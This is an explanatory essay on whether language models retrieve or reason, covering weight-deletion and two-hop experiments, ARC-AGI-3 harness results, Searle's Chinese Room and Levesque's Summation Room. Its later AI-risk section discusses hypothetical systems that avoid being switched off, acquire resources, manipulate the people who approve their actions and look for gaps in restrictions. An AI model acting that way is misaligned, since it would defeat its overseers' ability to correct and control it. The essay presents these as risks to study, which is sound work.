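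For factual questions, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents 55 percent of the time with the smaller model and 30 percent with the larger one. The researchers deliberately included facts the models got wrong, which may have lowered these figures. For math questions, the answer almost never appeared in the top 500, even when it was elsewhere in the sample. The influential documents often showed how to do the calculation, for example with code that computes a slope. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others, whereas each factual question depended on a mostly separate set of documents. Individual documents also usually had less influence on math answers than on factual ones.

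This is good evidence that the models were not looking up answers to the math questions. But the researchers measured influence on the whole written solution, so a document may have counted as influential partly because the models learned the usual wording of a solution from it. The researchers also chose tasks easy enough for the models to score at least 80 percent. And the models still relied on memory, because they had to learn and store the procedure before they could apply it.

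### Removing the weights tied to memorized text

If retrieval and reasoning use different parts of a model, researchers should be able to damage one without damaging the other. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues tried this with OLMo 2 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Its training text is public, so they could find passages it recited word for word.

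The method measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to small changes in its weights. A change that raises some weights and lowers others moves the model in a particular direction, and that direction has high curvature if the predictions quickly get much worse. Directions that help with grammar have high curvature on average because they matter for almost every sentence. A direction that only helps to recite one software license has low average curvature, since it matters a great deal for that license but hardly at all for other text.

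The researchers estimated these averages from about 20 million tokens of text. They split the weights of three late layers into components, each pairing a direction in the layer's input with a direction in its output. They estimated each component's curvature as λμ, where μ measures how strongly ordinary text activates the input direction and λ measures how much the output direction affects the prediction error. They kept the components with the highest estimated curvature, enough to make up 60 percent of the total, and deleted the rest.

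The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after the deletion.

| Task | Before | After | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciting memorized training passages | 99.9 | 3.4 | 3% |
| Reciting famous quotations | 99.9 | 16.1 | 16% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2 | 11.6 | 40% |
| Counting objects in a description | 62.4 | 39.6 | 63% |
| Grade-school word problems (GSM8K) | 67.5 | 44.7 | 66% |
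| Facts from memory (PopQA) | 80.7 | 59.8 | 74% |
| Facts from memory (TriviaQA) | 78.0 | 64.8 | 83% |
| The same kind of trivia with a source text to read | 76.0 | 72.0 | 95% |
| Formal fallacies | 54.0 | 52.0 | 96% |
| Logical deduction with three objects | 56.4 | 60.8 | 108% |
| True-or-false expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 | 106% |

The clearest comparison comes from the trivia questions, where the model lost about a sixth of its accuracy when it had to recall the facts but only a twentieth when it could read them in its context window. The deletion therefore damaged its parametric memory much more than its ability to find and use information in a text. The loss was greatest for rare facts. Accuracy on naming a company's chief executive fell by 78 percent, while accuracy on common facts, such as a country's largest city, barely changed.

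The edit hurt arithmetic more than factual recall, even though most people would call arithmetic a kind of reasoning. In one problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has 4 times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model wrote the same steps as the original model and correctly got 80 and 160, but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

The model may have memorized many small sums, but Merullo and colleagues caution that it might instead do arithmetic with precise machinery used only for that purpose, such as the helix that researchers have found in some models. Because most text contains no sums, such machinery would also have low average curvature, and the method would delete it along with memorized text. A comparison in the paper makes this second explanation somewhat more plausible. An older technique for suppressing memorized text cut recitation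 of the training passages to 6 percent, but the model still got 61 percent of the word problems right. The comparison is imperfect because that technique left 60 percent of the famous quotations intact.

The deletion also made the model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, and its scores on some logic tasks were low to begin with. Still, general damage can't explain why the model got so much worse at sums but better at true-or-false expressions. At least in this model, remembering facts and drawing logical conclusions depend partly on different weights.

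### Combining two stored facts

Researchers test what they call two-hop reasoning with questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" A model may have memorized that Nikola Tesla died at 86 and that element 86 is radon, but it still has to combine the two facts. This is easy if it can write out its steps, so researchers make it answer immediately. It then has to find the 86 internally and use it to look up the element.

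A correct answer may still come from a shortcut. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could answer "the United States" because her name often appears near those words, without working out the intermediate answer, the year. The researchers left out questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training, and others that a model might guess. The best models combined the facts about 80 percent of the time when the intermediate answer was a country, but only 5 percent of the time when it was a year. The models could evidently combine facts without the shortcut, but their success depended on the kind of fact, even among facts they knew.

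In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) invented facts so that the models could not have already memorized them. They trained four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, on facts such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 such couples, the training also included a combined question, such as where Russ's spouse was born, so that the models could learn how to answer it. For another 243 couples, the models learned only the separate facts. They could recall these facts and mostly combined them correctly when they wrote out their steps, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

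The models might have failed because they stored the facts in the wrong order. A network works through its layers once for each token, so it can use the second fact only if it stores that fact in a later layer than the first. If the order were random, the models should have answered correctly for about half the couples, but their accuracy was far lower. Balesni and colleagues also forced Llama 3 8B to store the first facts in earlier layers and the second facts in later ones, and it still failed.

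The models succeeded when both invented facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. They also succeeded when only one fact was invented and they already knew the other. For example, a model that had learned that Kevin's favorite programming language is Python could often say who created Kevin's favorite language. So the models could take two steps internally, but facts learned in brief extra training were harder to combine than facts from their original training. Researchers who tested only invented facts would have concluded that the models couldn't combine facts at all.

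Models have since improved on real facts. A newer set of questions like the one about Tesla made guessing and shortcuts difficult, and GPT-4 answered 9.7 percent of its two-hop questions correctly. Gemini 3 Pro, released in late 2025, got 60 percent of two-hop and 34 percent of three-hop questions right, but was near chance on four-hop questions. Google doesn't let users turn off this model's reasoning completely, so there is a small chance that some of its answers involved hidden steps.

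Gemini 3 Pro achieved these scores when the numbers from 1 to 300 followed the question in the prompt. Without them, it scored 46 percent on two-hop questions and 18 percent on three-hop questions. The numbers contain no facts about Tesla or radon, so they probably helped by letting the model do more processing before it had to answer. When the prompt contained lookup tables with all the relevant facts and repeated the problem, Claude Opus 4.5 got every two-hop and three-hop question right, so it could easily chain the steps when it didn't have to recall the facts from its parameters.

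### Unfamiliar games and a record of past reasoning

Another approach is to give models tasks whose solutions they can't have seen. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, which builds tests of general ability. Players receive no instructions and have to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all the games, and a player's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with them. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports early scores of 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Claude Opus 4.7.

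In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7 or 99.9 percent, depending on the harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* defines a harness as the software around a model, which controls its tools, what it remembers between requests and how it manages its context. ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for all models and lets each one choose which notes to carry forward. The other harness uses features designed by OpenAI to preserve the model's internal reasoning between requests and condense long conversations instead of cutting them off.

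ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for each level of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different levels of reasoning effort. When the levels match, the gap ranges from 36 points at maximum effort to about 80 at low effort. The model's score depended heavily on how much it reasoned with the standard harness, but was at least 96.7 percent at every level when its earlier reasoning was preserved.

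OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but without its earlier reasoning it had to work out the game again on each turn. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old messages instead of dropping them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

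This is strong evidence that memory can help a system reason. A person solving a puzzle over several evenings would have the same trouble if they kept a list of their moves but forgot each morning what they had concluded from them. In AI agent terms, the preserved reasoning is part of a usable record of the model's own past, and it contains much more information than a list of actions.

But the harnesses differed in more than memory. OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning preserved, so the standard harness also tests them in conditions they weren't trained for. Dropping old messages rather than summarizing them leaves the context window fuller, which OpenAI says can slightly impair performance. The company reports only the combined effect of its two settings on the score, and it has an interest in showing that its models are better than their official results suggest. Extra computation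 does not explain Astra's higher score, though, because on the games it solved with both harnesses, it used 49 percent fewer tokens with OpenAI's.

Preserved reasoning is also useful only when it is relevant to the current problem. In the *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, open models worked through several unrelated math problems in one context window and became less accurate on the later ones. The paper suggests that steps left over from earlier problems interfered with later ones, much as similar items interfere with each other in memory tests.

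A good record can't make up for weak reasoning either. With OpenAI's settings, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3 percent on the public games. Astra did much better on unpublished games with the standard harness, though scores on the two sets of games aren't strictly comparable. With its reasoning preserved, Astra at maximum effort needed fewer actions than the typical human player on 96 percent of levels. It kept compact notes, in a sort of algebra, on where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make next. If the games were new to it, it can't have retrieved these solutions from its training text, though practice on similar games could have taught it useful strategies. ARC Prize doesn't claim the result amounts to general human-level intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

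### Open problems in mathematics

Bloom's objection to OpenAI's 2025 claim was that the solutions already existed. He has since helped build a test that avoids this problem. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) presents 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026. Bloom chose them because they seemed especially interesting and difficult. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

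Five models each had one attempt at each of the 68 conjectures, with a budget of $300. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and the other four models resolved none. In additional attempts, often with larger budgets, Astra resolved three more. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the test's page from the research organization Epoch AI, lists 17 as solved by October 29, 2026, many of them through OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs. None of the tested models had training data recent enough to include any of these solutions.

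One of the three additional results concerns sets such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, in which every selection of numbers has a different sum. Erdős asked in 1931 how small the largest number in such a set can be. Doubling each time gives a largest number of 2ⁿ⁻¹ in a set of n numbers, and he conjectured that the largest number must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that for any fraction, however small, a large enough set can have a largest number below that fraction of 2ⁿ. The proof gets this new result by using old tools from linear algebra to build the sets from matrices.

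Besides the knowledge stored in their parameters, the models could search an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. All five had the same library, so access to papers can't explain why only Astra succeeded. On repeated attempts, Astra also found what appear to be three different arguments for each of the two conjectures it resolved in the official test. A model reproducing a hidden solution would more likely have given the same argument each time, though Adamczewski and Bloom have only compared the proofs superficially.

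A failure on this test is harder to interpret, because a model might find an argument and then fail to write it in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an earlier AI proof that took 18 pages of ordinary mathematics but 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep theorem that nobody had formalized. The test is therefore better evidence that Astra can derive new results than that the other models can't.

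### Two faculties or a range

Even a new proof can depend heavily on memory. Adamczewski and Bloom discuss a range that the mathematician Terence Tao described in a 2026 lecture. At one end, a model reproduces a solution from its training data. Toward the other, it combines known results and techniques in ways that can count as real research. It can be hard to tell where a particular proof falls in this range, and some famous problems may need only a small change to an existing method.

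Much simpler tasks also combine retrieval with reasoning. A model that calculates a slope has probably stored the procedure but still has to derive the answer for the particular numbers. Models can also memorize examples and learn a method at the same time. *GSM-Plus-BN* (2026) summarizes a study in which researchers trained models on logic puzzles, including ones about people who always lie or always tell the truth. The models memorized the training puzzles but also got better at new ones.

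The weight-removal experiment is the best evidence for two separate faculties, because it damaged factual recall and left most logical reasoning intact. But it did not damage all recall equally. Word-for-word recitation nearly disappeared, recall of rare facts declined more than recall of common ones, and the model could still easily use facts in its context window. Merullo and colleagues themselves describe a spectrum from memorization to reasoning.

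Retrieval and reasoning are therefore better understood as the ends of a range, at least in language models, though arithmetic doesn't fit neatly on it. A model that adds 20, 80 and 160 may be deriving an answer it has never stored, yet the deletion hurt its arithmetic more than its memory for facts. How much of an answer a model has stored seems to be separate from how specialized the weights that produce it are. A model could work out every sum from scratch and still lose the ability if someone deleted a small group of weights that it uses only for addition.

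## Thought experiments about stored answers and understanding

Philosophers have imagined an extreme case of retrieval without reasoning, a machine that stores every answer it gives and derives none. They have used this machine and others like it to test whether good answers prove that whoever gives them understands the questions. One of these philosophers, John Searle, later used similar reasoning to argue that computers lack the motives to threaten anyone.

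### A table of every conversation

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued against a definition of intelligence inspired by Turing's imitation game. Under this definition, a machine is intelligent if it can respond sensibly to whatever anyone types. By "intelligent" Block meant able to think or reason at all, not cleverer than others.

A person can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible one-hour conversations is finite. In principle, a large team with unlimited funds could list every conversation in which one side's replies are sensible. To keep those replies consistent, the team might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a questioner types sentence A, a machine that stores the list finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its next sentence, B. If the questioner answers with C, the machine finds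 the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and continues in the same way.

Block's machine would pass any one-hour test, but he writes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it and put it on the list. Block doesn't claim this about every machine, since one with general methods for learning and solving problems would produce its own answers. He concludes that behavior alone can't establish intelligence, because how a system produces the behavior also matters.

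Changing the numbers in a word problem to catch memorized answers would not work on this machine, because its table contains the changed problem too. Researchers would have to look inside it or notice its size. Block cites George Miller's estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical 20-word sentences, and supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. A conversation of 100 such sentences could then go (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, different ways, far more than the number of particles in the universe.

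Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is refuting a claim about what intelligence is. This is a good answer to a definition of intelligence, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether an actual machine is intelligent. He also suggests ways to shrink the table, such as storing shared openings only once or using the 850 words of Basic English. The programmers could also aim only to match most people, who get bored and ramble. He admits that these measures only postpone the problem, because the table still multiplies in size with each added sentence.

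The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested amending the definition so that a machine counts as intelligent only if it responds sensibly without such an explosion. Block answers that this concedes his point, because the amended definition depends on what happens inside the machine. He is right, but Dennett's condition is still useful in practice, because any real machine that can converse about anything for an hour must do more than look up whole conversations.

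### The Chinese Room

Searle's room contains rules instead of a table. In *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with instructions in English. People outside pass him stories and questions in Chinese. He works out which symbols to hand back by following the instructions, which identify the Chinese symbols only by their shapes. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't know that one of the stories is about a man and a burned hamburger.

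The person in Searle's Chinese room does what a computer does when it runs a program, so Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding. He uses "understanding" to mean grasping what the symbols stand for, since the room already has complete flexible competence. In his view, a computer that answers questions about stories understands nothing, just like a car or an adding machine.

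The best-known objection, called the systems reply, is that Searle is only one part of a system of man, instructions and paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorize the instructions and do all the work in his head, and that he would then contain the entire system but still not understand a word of Chinese. This answer is less conclusive than it sounds, because a person can carry out a process without being aware of everything it achieves.

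Other critics would put the computer in a robot with a camera and limbs to connect its symbols to things in the world. Searle replies that the camera's signals would reach him as more symbols he can't read. Stevan Harnad later defended a version of the robot proposal in *Other Bodies, Other Minds*, which proposes testing whether a machine can do everything a person can do, with a body as well as with words. He considered this test immune to Searle's argument, though he accepted that no test can guarantee that a machine has a mind.

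Still others propose a program that simulates every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle imagines a man who does the same with water pipes and valves, and says that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese. He thinks understanding depends on the physical and chemical powers of the brain, which other materials might also have. This leaves open what those powers are, and so how to tell whether a machine has them.

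### The Summation Room

The computer scientist Hector Levesque thought that the debate had made no progress because nobody knows what Searle's rulebook would contain. In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), Levesque replaced Chinese with addition, for which one can write a rulebook. Someone who has never learned to add sits in a room, receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers, and has to hand back the sum of each list.

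One way to do this is with a huge table, which Levesque calls Book A. It has ten billion chapters, one for each possible ten-digit number (counting those that start with zeros). Each chapter has ten billion sections, each section has ten billion subsections, and so on for twenty levels. The person uses the first number to choose a chapter, the second to choose a section, and so on until he reaches the sum. Levesque agrees with Searle that this person isn't adding, even if he has memorized the whole book.

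But Book A needs (10¹⁰)²⁰, or 10²⁰⁰, entries. Even if the universe had 10¹⁰⁰ atoms, as Levesque allows, rather than the usual estimate of about 10⁸⁰, each atom would have to hold 10¹⁰⁰ entries. A partial table with 10²⁰ entries, which Levesque considered the limit of what engineers could build in 2009, would have a 1 in 10¹⁸⁰ chance of containing a randomly chosen list.

Book B is the size of a pamphlet and has a 10 × 10 table with the sum of every pair of digits, along with procedures for using it. With three lookups, the person can add one digit to a three-digit running total. They do this for each of the twenty digits in the rightmost column, then move one column to the left. If the rightmost column adds up to 093, they write down 3 and start the next column from 009. The whole task takes 600 lookups (3 for each of 20 digits in 10 columns) in a table with 100 entries.

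Levesque claims that anyone who follows Book B is really adding, since schools teach addition in more or less this way. His other examples show that, for him, the size of the stored table does not decide whether someone is adding.

| Method | Stored sums | Is the person adding, according to Levesque? |
|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 4 | Yes |
| Book B, one digit at a time | 100 | Yes |
| Book D, two digits at a time | 10,000 | Yes |
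| Book C, ten digits at a time | 10²⁰ | Yes |
| Book A, the whole list at once | 10²⁰⁰ | No |

Even the person with Book C has to break the list into parts and combine the results, and could easily extend the method to longer lists. But if the task were only to add two ten-digit numbers, a single lookup in the same table would give the answer. Levesque would not call that adding, so he accepts that a machine can fake a small enough task.

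### What the size argument proves

Levesque argues against Searle's answer to the systems reply. Searle assumes that he could memorize the rulebook and still not know Chinese. Levesque thinks this depends on the book. If nobody can produce the sums without adding, he argues, it is hard to believe that anyone could fake an unrestricted conversation in Chinese, which is far more complicated.

This is a strong argument against treating Block's table as a model of any real machine. It is much weaker against Searle, who never relied on a table. The man in his thought experiment follows rules and does calculations on scratch paper, so his book is more like Book B. Levesque also grants that someone who follows Book B may not realize he is adding, and may never have heard of arithmetic. Searle could agree that this person is adding but point out that he has no idea what the digits stand for, just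 as Searle says he himself has no idea what the Chinese symbols mean.

Addition is also a favorable example for Levesque, because a person who reliably gets sums by a general method can add, and there is nothing more to the skill. Searle's critics think understanding a language is similar, while Searle thinks it requires something more, so the example can't settle their disagreement. The Summation Room shows that good enough behavior requires flexible competence, but it doesn't show whether a conscious grasp of meaning comes with that competence.

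### Language models are too small to be tables

The size argument applies to language models. At the rate Morris and colleagues measured, a model with 1.05 trillion parameters can store about 3.8 × 10¹² bits. There are about 10³⁰ ways to pair two 15-digit numbers, so storing even one bit of each product would take more than 10¹⁷ times that capacity. GPT-5 got nearly all multiplications of this size right when it reasoned at length, so it can't have looked up more than a negligible share of the products.

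The argument works only when the possible questions greatly outnumber the answers a model can store. A large model can store the answers to a published test. People also tend to ask similar things, so a model might answer many everyday questions mostly from memory.

The argument also doesn't show that a model uses the textbook method. Levesque imagined a person who gets every sum right, but language models without tools often don't. Claude 3.5 Haiku combines a rough estimate with a memorized last digit. This method is much more compact than a table of every sum, but it doesn't guarantee that every digit of a longer sum will be correct.

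The size argument does establish compression, meaning that a small amount of stored information can replace a much larger amount. Book B is a compressed version of Book A. Likewise, a language model that answers questions that were not in its training data must have learned patterns or procedures that cover many cases. This is some evidence of flexible competence, but no evidence of a conscious grasp of meaning. Hardly anyone thinks a pocket calculator is aware of numbers, even though it compresses an enormous table of sums into a few circuits.

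The New Statesman (2024) compares the Chinese Room with a thought experiment by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in which two English speakers live alone on separate islands and exchange messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns which messages usually follow which, and begins to answer in place of one of them. It manages small talk, but when the other islander asks how to fend off a bear with some sticks, it can't help because it has never encountered bears or sticks. Unlike Searle's argument, this one implies a failure that researchers can test for. Current language models can usually give sensible advice on such a problem, though their training text contains far more about bears than the octopus's messages did.

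### Searle's argument that computers have no motives

The Chinese Room behaves exactly like someone who understands Chinese. If its rules are good enough to answer a question about how to make a poison, the recipe works whether or not anyone in the room can read it. In his 2014 review of *Superintelligence* for The New York Review of Books, Searle nevertheless treated consciousness as relevant to danger. In that book, the philosopher Nick Bostrom warns that machines much more intelligent than people could destroy humanity.

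MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), a reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes the review at length. Searle's argument has these steps:

1. A computer that sets out on its own to destroy people must have real motives, based on beliefs and desires.
2. Nothing can have real motives without being conscious.
3. Computers are not conscious, and only behave as if they had a psychology because people design them to.
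4. Computers therefore have no motives and can't set out to destroy anyone.

Searle supports the third step with a point about arithmetic. According to COVE's *John R. Searle, “What Your Computer Can’t Know” (2014)*, he holds that when a computer adds 2 and 2 and prints 4, it is manipulating symbols, and the result has no significance until a person interprets it as a number.

Peter Levine notes in *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords* that Searle accepts that people can misuse computers, as they can any tool. Searle also finds it easy to imagine a conscious person programming robots to kill. But he rejects the prospect of computers rising up "all by themselves". To reach that conclusion from the fourth step, he also has to assume that a computer would need a motive to destroy people on its own.

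### Russell's argument from the quality of decisions

The computer scientist Stuart Russell denies that assumption in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). He was replying to an essay by Jaron Lanier and to other skeptics, not to Searle. But Bostrom's institute, FHI, published his comment as a description of its position. Russell writes that the main concern is "simply the ability to make high-quality decisions". He judges a decision by how well its expected outcome scores on a utility function, a formula, presumably supplied by a human designer, that assigns a value to each outcome.

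He then argues that the formula may leave out something people care about, because human values are very hard to specify. A capable enough system will also try to keep itself running and acquire resources, since both help it do the task. It will try to maximize the formula's score regardless of what the formula omits. If the system is powerful enough, the harm could be irreversible.

Russell points out that when an objective depends on only some of the variables a system controls, the system will often push the others to extremes. Suppose a program schedules delivery drivers to maximize the number of parcels they deliver. If a driver delivers 10 parcels an hour and works h hours a day, the total is 10h, and the driver has 24 − h hours of rest. The objective leaves out rest, so the program sets h to 24 and rest to zero. This happens because rest and deliveries compete for the same hours. A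 variable that doesn't affect the objective might otherwise stay at a reasonable value.

In a separate essay for Edge, Russell distinguishes being better at making decisions from making better decisions. A machine that turns all available matter into paper clips may choose its methods brilliantly, but any ordinary person would find the result stupid. He proposes that machines learn what people value by watching them. A household robot, for example, might learn that people like coffee by watching its owner in the morning. This would give the robot some flexibility in handling human wishes, and a machine without it would be more dangerous.

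### Where the arguments part

Russell can accept the first three steps of Searle's argument. Neither he nor Bostrom says that a machine will hate people or want anything in the way a person does, so Searle was mainly refuting a claim that Bostrom had not made. As MIRI points out, a footnote in *Superintelligence* calls the question of a machine's "true intentionality" irrelevant to the book's concerns.

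The disagreement is over whether a computer needs motives to do harm that nobody intended. Searle's own examples count against him. He says nobody cares whether a computer is conscious if it can fly planes, drive cars or win at chess, but a computer that can fly a plane without being conscious can also crash one. In *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* (2014), Bill Hibbard similarly says that Searle has things backwards, because the danger lies in what a machine does. His example is a machine that changes the people who approve its actions so that they approve more.

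Searle also denied that Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, literally played chess, because it wasn't conscious of playing. MIRI replies by imagining a person trapped on a giant board where Deep Blue controls a robotic knight that can crush them. That person would care which moves the computer makes and how good they are, and learning that it isn't really playing wouldn't help them.

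Software can do great damage without malice. In 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital made millions of automated trades in 45 minutes and lost the company $440 million. The program did not work around anyone's attempts to stop it, so Searle could call this an ordinary accident, like the collapse of a bridge. Russell predicts something worse, a system that avoids being switched off because it can't finish its task if it is off.

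That prediction is the least secure part of Russell's argument, because it assumes a system that pursues an objective over time. A calculator doesn't do this, and neither does a program that only answers the question it is given. The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom MIRI quotes, objects that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". Russell needs only that the system choose its actions by how well they serve an objective, which doesn't require wanting in Pinker's sense. But we would have to examine a particular AI system to know whether it works this way, since a definition of intelligence can't settle that.

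Lanier (2014), in *The Myth Of AI*, objects that the intelligence hardly matters. He imagines cheap drones that fly around killing people, and asks whether it matters if teenagers, terrorists, an AI system or a random process controls them. He concludes that the danger lies in the "actuator", the part that acts on the physical world, and that society should control that instead. This is a good reason to restrict such drones, but a system good at making decisions might look for gaps in the restrictions, which a random process wouldn't do. Russell adds that such a system could already reach most of the world's infrastructure through the internet.

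### Whether danger requires understanding

Consciousness could still matter indirectly. MIRI concedes that a machine might need it to plan or to model other minds as well as people do. If so, unconscious machines would be safer, but only because they were less capable, and tests of what they can do would be a better guide to their safety than arguments about what they feel. If a machine became conscious as it gained these abilities, Searle's reason for thinking it harmless would no longer apply. Its welfare might then matter too, which MIRI thinks is the one clear difference consciousness would make.

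Flexible competence is more closely connected to danger, though some harm requires no understanding of either kind. A land mine in effect has a table with one entry, which is to explode when something presses on it. It is deadly, but people can avoid it or dig it up, and it will never respond in a new way.

Block extended his table from conversation to a robot with a stored action for every situation it could meet. If the programmers had copied a murderer's choices into it, the robot would be as dangerous as the murderer but no more intelligent than a toaster. This table would be even larger than the one for conversation, which is already too large to build. A real machine that can do harm in situations nobody foresaw, and get around people's attempts to stop it, therefore has to work out at least some of its actions.

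## Arguments about which capabilities make AI dangerous

A machine needs several abilities to work out its own actions in unfamiliar situations, and writers on AI risk disagree about which of them matter for risk. Computers have long been better than people at storage and arithmetic. Some writers think this shows that a machine can surpass people at something without threatening anyone. Others think storage and speed will matter a great deal once machines can also reason and plan.

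### Whether "smarter than humans" means anything

In 2017, the technology writer Kevin Kelly published an essay against what he called the myth of a superhuman AI. He objects to ranking intelligence on a single scale, with small animals near the bottom, people higher up and future machines above them. In his view, a mind is made up of separate abilities, such as deduction, spatial reasoning, and short-term and long-term memory. A squirrel can remember where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is worse than people at most other things.

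Kelly calls a calculator "a genius in math" and says that Google's memory already exceeds human memory in one respect. Yet nobody calls Google superhuman, because people can do many things it can't. He expects later machines to surpass people in many more ways, but no single machine to surpass them in all. Machines as a group have beaten human bodies at running, lifting and precise cutting, but after 200 years of industry no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does. Kelly's explanation is that a general-purpose tool does each job worse than a tool made for that job, and he thinks this trade-off applies to minds too.

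The Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten replied to Kelly in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post on the blog of CITP, the university's technology policy center. He argues that superintelligence could exist even if everything Kelly says is true, because a machine doesn't need to resemble a human mind or have unlimited abilities to outperform one. His example is playing center field in baseball, which requires the separate skills of running, throwing, hitting accurately and hitting powerfully. Every major league center fielder is vastly better than Felten at the position because they are better at each of these skills.

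One mind is better than another on a list of abilities if it scores at least as high on every item and higher on at least one. Intelligence can therefore have many dimensions without making "smarter than humans" meaningless. The comparison fails only when each mind is ahead on something, as with people and squirrels. A reader objected in the comments that coaches know which skills a center fielder needs and can measure them, while nobody has such a list for intelligence. This makes it hard to prove that a machine is ahead on everything, but a machine could still be ahead.

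Beating people at everything is a demanding standard, though. Suppose a machine has a 90 percent chance of beating people at any given ability, and that these chances are independent. Its chance of beating them at all of ten abilities would be about 35 percent, and at all of a hundred, less than 0.003 percent. Real abilities overlap, so the true chances would be higher, but Kelly's claim that no machine does everything better than people could stay true for a long time.

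A machine could be dangerous before it surpasses people at everything. An AI system that was better than people at planning, persuasion and finding flaws in software would be a serious problem even if it couldn't fold laundry. Kelly's argument therefore doesn't rule out a system that outperforms people on most of the abilities that matter for risk.

His trade-off also looks less convincing than it did in 2017. GPT-6 Astra has disproved a conjecture of Erdős and solved unfamiliar puzzle games in fewer actions than a typical person, without its developers building a separate machine for each. An AI system can use a calculator or a search program, so it doesn't have to contain the best tool for every job.

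Felten expects machines to overtake people in one ability after another rather than all at once. If he is right, it matters a great deal which abilities come last. Machines surpassed people early at storage and arithmetic, and those abilities by themselves gave machines very little power over anyone.

### What storage, speed and copying could add

One view is that storage, speed and copying multiply a system's other abilities, so they could matter enormously to a system that already thinks as well as a person. Calculators and search engines may be harmless only because they have so few other abilities.

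*Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) quotes the definitions of three forms of superintelligence from Bostrom's 2014 book. Speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. Collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds that together far outperform any existing system. Quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Only the quality form requires better thinking than a person's. With enough hardware, a system that thinks only as well as a person might reach the other two.

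*Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala 2012) gives a fuller list of what a digital mind might gain over a human one. Even small differences in speed add up, since a mind that runs 10 percent faster than an equally skilled rival gains more than an extra month of thinking each year.

More processors don't always bring more speed, however, because some steps have to wait for others. Sotala cites Amdahl's law, which gives the speedup from n processors when a fraction f of the work can run in parallel:

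speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

If 90 percent of a program can run in parallel, a thousand processors make it about 9.9 times faster, and no number of processors can make it more than 10 times faster. The same reasoning applies to research if machines speed up only the thinking. If half the time in a drug study goes to growing cells and following patients, infinitely fast thinking would only make the study twice as fast. Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that a lack of intelligence is all that holds progress back, and objects that nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism by thinking about it. The objection is much weaker for work that consists mostly of thinking, such as mathematics or programming.

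Faster hardware may also matter less than better methods. Sotala cites a production planning benchmark on which performance improved by a factor of 43 million between 1988 and 2003. Faster machines account for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. This is only one benchmark, but it suggests that a system able to improve its own methods could gain more than a system that only got faster chips.

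Sotala suggests that extra parallel hardware could work like a larger working memory, letting a mind consider more in each decision. Skeptic's *Why We Should Be Concerned About Artificial Superintelligence* makes the bolder claim that better working memory alone "could enable some amazing feats". Language models offer a partial test of this claim, since they can repeat far longer lists of digits than people can, but this ability hasn't made them excel at everything else.

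The ARC-AGI-3 results are better evidence that memory multiplies other abilities. Both GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored much higher when the software preserved their earlier reasoning, but the older model still failed most of the test.

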